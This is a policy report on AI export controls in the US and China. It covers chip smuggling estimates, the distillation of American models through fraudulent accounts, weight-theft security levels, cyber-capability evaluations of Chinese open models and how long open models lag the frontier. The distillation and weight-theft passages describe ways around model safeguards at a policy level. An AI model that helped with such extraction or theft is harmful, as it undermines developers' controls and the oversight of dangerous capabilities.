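| Hosted service | Use of a model, with the weights on the provider's servers | The provider, or a government that can order it to stop | Common |
| Chips on the partner's soil under American operators | Local computing power, plus legal authority over the site | The operator can stop the service; the host can cut the power or seize the machines | Exists, though most of the Abu Dhabi campus is still planned |
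| Joint ownership of compute | A share of the machines, and of their use if the contract provides for it | Depends on the contract and on where the machines are | Exists among European governments, but not as a US-allied frontier cluster |
| Joint ownership of weights | A share in control of the model, or a copy of it | Nobody, once each partner has a usable copy | Proposed only |

A hosted service costs the partner least and is enough for most purposes. A hospital in Osaka that uses a model to summarise patients' records gains little from having the chips in Japan, unless privacy law requires them to be there. But the service can end without warning, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

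Hosting the chips gives a country less protection against a US cutoff than it appears to. If OpenAI runs its model on machines in Abu Dhabi, it still controls the weights, and Washington can still order it to cut off service. The host could seize the building, but its engineers might find only encrypted files that they could not run. The host does gain bargaining power, because an American company with billions of dollars of equipment in the country has a strong interest in persuading Washington not to interrupt the service. The host could also use the chips to run an open-weight model if it were willing to break with its supplier.

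Joint ownership would protect access more, but a financial stake alone does little. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was one of the four initial equity investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. It can expect a return if the project succeeds, but shareholders don't normally receive computing time. For a stake to protect access, the contract would have to reserve some of the machines for each owner and specify what happens if the host government forbids their use.

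European governments already have such an arrangement in the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers and share time on them. These machines mainly serve science and industry, and the partners don't jointly own a frontier model. In December 2026, ASML and the French developer Mistral promised to build European computing capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), but that is a project between companies.

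Sharing a frontier model among governments would be harder. The research group Forethought has suggested basing a joint AI project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. Its members jointly financed the satellites, and each member's share reflected how much it used them. The United States began with 61 per cent, which gave it a reason to join a shared system instead of building one alone. A similar AI project could train a model with pooled money and reserve computing time for each member.

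The members would then have to decide where to keep the weights. If every government had a copy, none could lose access, but thieves would have many more places to attack and no member could take a copy back. Keeping the only copy in the United States would reduce the risk of theft but leave the other members dependent on Washington. They could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that the model could run only if, for example, any four of six members agreed. No government could then start the model alone, but the one hosting the machines could still switch them off, so the members would also need a second site in another country with enough chips to run the model.

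## China's limits on its own models, firms and investors

A country without a share in an American model can still download a strong Chinese one, as long as Chinese developers keep publishing weights and their government lets them. The government's permission has become less certain. Since December 2025, Beijing has undone a foreign takeover of an AI company and begun to register AI technology before it leaves the country. It has also proposed requiring export licences for the strongest Chinese models, but did not seem to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026.

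### Foreign takeovers and foreign money

A company that buys an AI developer gets its engineers, code and weights at once, so a government that wants to keep the technology at home has to watch acquisitions. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. A July 2026 column in Business Standard puts Meta's bid at $2 billion. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry examined the deal, and that a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, then reversed the deal. The case showed other Chinese founders that moving their companies abroad might not put them out of Beijing's reach.

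According to the same column, officials also ordered Moonshot AI to get government approval before taking foreign venture capital. Officials wanted wider limits on who may invest in Chinese AI startups but had not yet imposed them, according to a Reuters report that the column cites.

American policy is part of the reason for these limits. In August 2023 the United States restricted American investment in Chinese AI. The state newspaper Global Times complained in *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* that some American funds then made their Chinese companies leave China. It gave the example of an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. If this case is typical, the American investment rules were bringing Chinese technology to the United States, which gave Beijing good reason to object.

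### Staff and imported chips

Beijing has handled travel less formally. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States. Experienced researchers know which training methods worked and which failed, and an export list can't easily cover that knowledge.

The government can also tell companies which foreign chips to buy or avoid, as with the H200s held up in Hong Kong. Its most likely motive is to keep Chinese developers buying from Chinese chipmakers, although those developers will have less compute for their models in the meantime.

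### Discussions in mid-2026

The Business Standard column also cites reports that the Commerce Ministry had called in large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. A few months earlier, legal scholars had met to draft an economic-security law for AI that might have let Beijing limit frontier systems to domestic release or withhold them from the public altogether. Neither the meetings nor the draft imposed binding rules.

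The ministry's consultations seem to have led to a proposal. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote in October that departments had been revising the export rules since the first half of the year and had taken in comments from industry, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The proposal was much milder than the scholars' idea and would not confine frontier models as a class to the Chinese market.

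### The export catalogue and the registration rule

China has kept a catalogue of export-controlled technologies since 2001. Technologies listed as prohibited cannot be exported, and those listed as restricted need a licence. Exporters of most other technology only have to record the contract. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. More recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, for which other countries depend on Chinese production.

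On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to China's export controls in Announcement No. 48, 23 of them on AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Beijing moved faster on some walking robots and the software that trains their models. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) reports that China announced final controls on them on 30 November, effective 29 December.

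One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue appears, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the Commerce Ministry. The rule covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring ownership or control of it to a foreign party. Exporters must also register transfers they had begun but not finished by 16 October. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for such a requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and reads the clause on changes of control as turning the Manus decision into a general rule.

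DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed the process. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models for open release and overseas licensing. Registering a technology is not the same as getting an export licence, though some headlines called this an approval. The cases show that developers were still publishing weights in late October and thought it prudent to tell the ministry first.

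### Which models would need a licence

The draft would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, which includes its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, roughly the count of its weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

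The compute threshold is the same as in the American control on model weights that BIS deleted in November. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. The parameter test already covers four models: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and a related Qwen model.

The difference comes from how Chinese developers save compute. Many build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each fragment of text. The name of the fourth model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, it would reach the compute threshold only after

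10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

of training text. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would reach it after about 7 trillion. A compute test alone would therefore miss many of the strongest Chinese models. The parameter test will catch more of them as they grow. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

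Companies will find the top-ten test hardest to apply. The draft names no ranking body, and its criteria include worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. A cheap, popular model could qualify even if several others are more capable, and could lose that status a month later.

Under a separate test, the draft would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A model trained on a hospital network's records, which might count as important data, could need a licence even if the records never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes an exception if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer met several other conditions, including that the model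 does not reproduce the important data.

Other entries would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code to attack critical systems, and require a licence to export AI that helps search for software flaws. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists some chip designs and the software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

### Hosted services and weights abroad

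The licence requirement for a restricted model would depend on what the foreign customer receives. The Commerce Ministry set out most of the distinctions in questions and answers published with the draft.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Over a network, through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
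| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| As weights that a foreign customer runs itself | Licence |
| As newly published open weights | Automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | No licence |

The ministry agrees with the lawyers who objected to the American order of June 2026 that using a hosted model does not export it. But if a developer in Shanghai copies its model to its own server in Frankfurt to give faster answers, it has moved the weights abroad and needs a licence, even though no other company holds them.

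That German server might also need American permission, because BIS limits compute for Chinese companies abroad. A Chinese developer that wants to serve European users on a large scale from servers in Europe would have to satisfy both governments or use chips outside American control.

Developers would still have to file for the automatic licence to export open weights, but the ministry promises that they can export almost as soon as they file. The ministry could later narrow the exemption, and Akin notes that it has not released all the details. ChinaTalk points out that the treatment of public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

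### The case for publishing and the case for holding back

Chinese developers have gained a great deal from publishing their models' weights. They entered the market after the Americans, and openness won them trust and users abroad, though at some cost in revenue. It also saves them chips, because a foreign company that downloads Kimi K3 runs it on its own hardware, while Moonshot has to supply the compute for one that uses its hosted service. China is short of compute, so a general move from open weights to hosted services would be expensive.

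The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argued in July that China would lose influence by restricting its best models, because users provide feedback and other companies build products around the models they can get. This is a strong argument against a general export ban but a weaker one against the October draft, which doesn't restrict hosted services and lets developers publish after filing. The draft could still deter customers who chose open weights to guard against being cut off.

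Supporters of tighter limits see leading technology as a bargaining tool. A commentary in HK01, a Hong Kong news outlet, describes the listed technologies as national assets and argues that China can now answer American chip controls with controls of its own. The argument is stronger for solar panels, where China leads the world, than for language models, where the best American ones are still ahead. If a buyer were refused a Chinese model, it could turn to an American supplier, though it would probably pay more and not get the weights.

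The Commerce Ministry stresses misuse more than any other reason. It warns that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI to attack power systems, defence companies or government networks. The concern has some basis. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

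Developers have already become more cautious. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model but not its weights. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the draft, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the proposal. Alibaba may also have wanted the revenue from a model that customers can use only through its own service.

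One compromise is to remove hacking material from a model's training, so that the developer can still publish the weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called this a good balance of cost and effectiveness but said no method removes the risk completely.

### The official line on exclusive groupings

China's government presents its controls as compatible with openness. After ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines, according to VOA. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) says the catalogue isn't directed at any country or company.

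The claim is fair on paper, since the draft's AI entries set technical tests that apply to all destinations, while American rules name China and other countries. But officials decide on licences and could treat an applicant selling to Pakistan differently from one selling to Japan. The ministry has also promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China backs. That would favour members, though more mildly than a ban on everyone else.

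### Talks with Washington in autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials have mostly discussed how to handle dangerous AI incidents. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious incidents to each other. It was still not working in mid-November, and officials relied on direct contacts. Before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

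Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports. Trump spoke of expanding cooperation on AI but opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

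Neither government appears to have announced easier access to chips or models as a result. Warnings are easier to agree on, because a government can report that an AI system has escaped a test without handing over the system. Shared testing methods would be more sensitive, since a good test of hacking ability also shows a developer what to train for. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

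## How restrictions leak and how much time they buy

Chips and model outputs keep reaching Chinese developers in breach of American rules while American and Chinese officials discuss warnings. The restrictions described so far therefore mainly delay outsiders. An outsider can buy smuggled chips, train on a leading model's answers, steal its weights, or build a similar model independently. Researchers have useful estimates of how many chips smugglers move and how soon rival models catch up. They know much less about what developers gain from copying answers, and almost nothing about how often anyone steals weights.

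### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) expected that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China, and thought enforcement should ideally limit this to tens or hundreds. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In its median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute and 6 per cent of the inference compute that China acquired that year.

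The higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimated the total in two ways. On the supply side, Epoch added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had been diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number to account for allegations that might be false, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. On the demand side, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle.

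| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch assumed about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The two methods roughly agree, which lends the estimate some support. Agreement with other researchers lends less, because Epoch's grey-market count uses CNAS's figures for the volume per seller, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also started from CNAS's work.

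Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged chips. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. The indictment states outright that only $510 million worth arrived. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Washington has since blacklisted. Epoch's figure for it rests on press reports of chips missing from its data centres. Most of the smaller cases involve a few thousand chips or fewer. One of them, involving 1,776 H100s and the company Hao Global, led to a plea deal, but courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

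In customs records for 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers with the same mix of chips as the Supermicro servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents on this route alone. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port.

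Smuggled chips also cost more. Epoch reports that they may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese buyer gets half to two-thirds as much computing power for its money. Enforcement can therefore slow a developer even when it fails to stop the shipments, though a well-funded company may pay the higher price.

### Distillation

American developers complain more about distillation than about smuggling. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract abilities from its Claude models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek.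 Anthropic also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint 11 days earlier, in a letter to the House committee on China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes its claim that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. The accusations have since multiplied:

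- In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest campaign it knew of, as Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report for the state newspaper Global Times.
- On 8 September, American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic's own list had grown to seven laboratories.
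- On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

These claims include the number of exchanges but not what the Chinese developers gained from them. Anthropic told Fox News that it could not precisely quantify the improvement, though it called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial". An American company can see an account's requests but not what the account's owner later trains on.

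Simple arithmetic gives some idea of the volume. If the average exchange ran to 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges would contain 80 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba spent 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations training one of its Qwen3 models, which uses 22 billion parameters at a time. At six operations per active parameter per token, that corresponds to

4.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 22 billion) ≈ 36 trillion tokens.

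All the exchanges would then come to about 0.2 per cent of the training text for one model. Copied answers on this scale cannot replace ordinary training, but they could still be valuable in the later rounds, when a developer uses a much smaller set of good examples to teach the model to reason or write software. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are under 1 per cent of all the exchanges, so Anthropic's figures give little reason to think that DeepSeek's models depend on Claude, whatever it may have taken from OpenAI.

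In the best-known accusation, the White House alleged in July that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made the claim in a post on X. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that he said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. The dates leave only a little time for distillation, because the June shutdown meant that Fable 5 was open to the public for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in a final round of training, but it must have built most of the model earlier or without them.

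China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegation outright and argued that developers in both countries commonly distil models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Companies do commonly distil their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges, but that doesn't excuse opening fraudulent accounts with a competitor. Computer Weekly adds that the American developers have also been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

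Both sides of the debate over chip controls find support in these cases. Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic goes further and concludes that chip controls are working, because copying at scale requires advanced chips (Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Anthropic's argument seems only partly right. Training once on 80 billion tokens would take about 0.2 per cent of the compute used for that Qwen model, so a shortage of chips would hardly prevent it. Chips matter far more for training the base model that the copied answers improve, and for any trial-and-error training that follows.

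Distillation might also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at hacking relative to its general ability because Anthropic's classifiers block the most dangerous answers, so there are few to copy. If so, safeguards on a hosted model would slow the spread of the abilities that worry governments most. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and one model is little evidence. By contrast, American testers found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, which Anthropic did not accuse in February, was closer to the frontier at hacking than overall.

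### Theft of weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including abilities blocked in the public version. The American accusations against Moonshot and the others concern chips and model answers, not stolen weights. The absence of accusations of weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful thief has good reason to stay quiet and, unlike a chip smuggler, doesn't need a visible market. Nobody has a sound basis for estimating the number of thefts.

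Analysts rate the defences instead. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels according to the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and dishonest employees;
4. the routine operations of the most capable states;
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

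RAND concluded that protection against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over several years. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted stronger security for its best model, but its standard did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at the company. Such a programme is the most likely way for a rival government to obtain the weights. A developer's ability to keep out criminals is therefore weak evidence that a national restriction will hold.

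The gain from stealing a model's weights depends on which models are available without theft. If an open-weight model will match the stolen one in six months, the theft puts the thief about six months ahead of someone who waits. The gain is larger if the developer has kept the model from the public. In both cases, the stolen copy immediately starts to fall behind newer models, unless the thief can steal the next one or has enough chips to keep training it.

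### Independent development and open release

The most certain leak is that other developers eventually build a comparable model and some publish the weights, which involves no wrongdoing. Several organisations have measured how long this takes.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four to six months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, depending on how catching up was defined. It compared the best open model available on each day with the best closed models of earlier dates, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and estimated the uncertainty in each score by repeatedly resampling the results. The average lag was four months under a lenient test, which required the open model to do better than the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. It was six months when the open model had to have the higher score.

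Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only on hacking, and reported the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

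In May, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had implied a lag of about two months.

| Evaluator and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models against best closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
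| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models against closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one public set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent against 78. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar gap on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private ones.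 The lag also varies with the skill, and was about seven months on a test of following furniture-assembly photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

All these figures probably understate the distance to the best model that exists, because laboratories don't always release their strongest work. The joint test of Kimi K3 in July shows how far behind an open model can be when its rivals have just made a large advance. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the American models gained the most serious level of control 20 times on average, and K3 never did. The testers did not convert these results into months. They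 also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so they compared K3 with what the developers have, which is more than the public can use.

### From months of lag to length of task

A lag of four months means more when models are improving quickly. One common measure of ability is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, a lag of L months leaves the follower behind by a factor of

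2^(L/4).

A four-month lag shortens the tasks a follower can do by a factor of 2, a seven-month lag by about 3.4 and an eight-month lag by 4. If the leading model can do a task that takes a person 16 hours, followers at those lags can do tasks that take a person about 8, 4.8 and 4 hours.

The result depends heavily on how fast task length doubles. If it doubled every seven months instead, a seven-month lag would mean a factor of only 2, and a four-month lag a factor of about 1.5.

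The calculation also assumes that a lag measured on one set of tests applies to long tasks. This may understate how far behind the follower is on those tasks, since AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged more on simulated networks, which require sustained work, than on short exercises. But AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than exercises, and because a model may stall on a network either because it can't plan for long or because it doesn't know how to get past one particular step.

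Progress is also uneven. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI had measured how far open models lag behind models from before these jumps, and it warned that this lag doesn't predict how soon open models will make the same jumps. A follower that took four months to match the previous advance might need ten for this one, or two if the leaders' methods became widely known.

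For a defender, how many months the lead lasts matters more than the factor by which the leader is ahead. A hospital that wants to repair its systems before criminals can run a model as good as Mythos Preview cares about when such a model becomes freely available. After that, it doesn't help the hospital that the leader's models are on average two or four times better than the follower's. The factor may matter more for an army or a company in direct competition, since the leader can use a better model every day that the gap lasts.

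### How much of the lag the restrictions cause

The time restrictions buy is the actual lag minus the lag that would exist without them. Nobody can observe the lag without restrictions. American developers would probably lead for a while even under free trade, because they have more capital and started earlier.

It would be wrong to attribute all of Moonshot's lag to the restrictions, because a developer with ample chips can also trail the leader. Meta, an American company, faced no export controls on its chips and had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Yet its Muse Spark, from April 2026, scored slightly below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, also from April 2026, scored below a Google model released five months earlier. The scores are too uncertain, and two models are too few, to estimate how many months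 of Moonshot's lag the restrictions caused.

Trends in the lag also do not show how much the restrictions have held back Chinese developers. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026. AISI found that the lag on hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then narrowed to between 4 and 7 months. Over the same period, Washington tightened some chip controls and loosened others, smuggling grew, and developers changed how they trained their models. The published gaps could mean that the restrictions kept Chinese developers from drawing level, or that they made little difference to the best models.

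Training compute gives better evidence of a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative. K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150. Developers normally need less compute to repeat a result than to reach it first, because methods improve and the leader has shown what works. Distillation may have helped as well. K2.5 therefore shows that restricted developers can follow closely with much less compute, but not what they would have built with ten times as much. Critics of chip controls can't use it alone to show that a country able to do this doesn't need the chips.

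### Matching a model without matching its scale

A country can have a frontier-level model and still be unable to run it for many people. Chip controls affect large-scale use more directly than possession, and the American lead in large-scale use looks much longer.

About 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and 10 per cent to China, a ratio of 7.2. Epoch AI finds that the new computing power sold worldwide doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at the same pace, it would take

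9 × log₂(7.2) ≈ 26 months

to reach the amount the United States has now. That is a lag of more than two years in scale, compared with four to eight months in the ability of the best models. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and China's growth depends on decisions in both capitals, so the true figure could be well below or above it.

The same method can convert smuggled compute into months of growth. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, they had increased it by half, which is worth about five months of growth. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling would make it about three and ten months. Smuggling at the high estimate would have removed much of the controls' effect on scale, but at the median estimate most of the gap remained.

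China can't easily close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI argues that export controls on chipmaking machines make it more expensive to produce chips at the scale frontier training and inference need. The software for Chinese chips is also less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept higher costs on Chinese ones when they have no choice.

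Anyone who downloads a large open model also faces this problem. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says that running K3 well takes racks of Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 chips, which cost $4 million to $6 million per rack. A ministry could buy one rack for its own staff. A company serving a whole country would need many, and demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Customers of a developer with too few chips get slower answers or stricter limits on use, even if its model is as good as an American one.

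A delay in scale can also become a delay in capability by slowing research. Suppose two laboratories have equally good models that can each do an engineer's work, but one has ten times the compute. That laboratory can run ten times as many copies on experiments and may soon have a better model. The extra copies will help less if they all have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

A small group planning a cyberattack needs far less compute. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at roughly $85 for the closed models and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. V4 Pro cost $1.19. K3 completed the 32-step attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. If the attempts are independent, ten tries with K3 would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and even at $85 each they would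 cost $850. The odds would be worse against a real company, because the simulated network had no defenders to notice a failed attempt and block the next one.

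## How excluded and partly included countries respond

A country without access to the best American models can wait several months for an open-weight model of similar ability, but many governments want something more dependable. They can bargain with the US government and American companies, build computing capacity and models at home, share the cost with other countries, adopt Chinese open models, or negotiate contracts that limit the damage if they are cut off. Most combine several of these, though by early December 2026 they had built much less than they had announced.

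### Bargaining for access

Bargaining for access is the cheapest response and often the quickest. Anthropic gave Canada's government access to Mythos in early June 2026, according to Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026). *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* (Financial Express) reports that a group of Indian companies and agencies also received it that month and were testing it for cybersecurity work. Neither country had to build anything first. Any government using the older Mythos Preview could keep it after the June order.

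The European Union has negotiated for access to chips. In July 2026, following a trade deal with the United States, the European Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (2026), the letters are meant to ensure that European computing projects can get the chips they need. They may help while chips are scarce, but the companies' promises can't bind the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which could require export licences for Europe as it did for Singapore.

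### India's home-built models

India already had a national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, when the June order came. Its budget is ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), or roughly $1 billion. Of this, ₹4,563 crore is for compute and ₹1,971 crore is for models, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). By June 2026 the programme had brought more than 45,000 GPUs, the processors used for most AI work, into a shared pool. By August, 237 projects had used its subsidised computing time.

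The government is also backing 12 projects that build models. The amounts listed in Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* add up to about ₹2,194 crore. Nearly half goes to BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering university IIT Bombay. Sarvam AI, a startup that has also raised private money, gets ₹247 crore of computing support.

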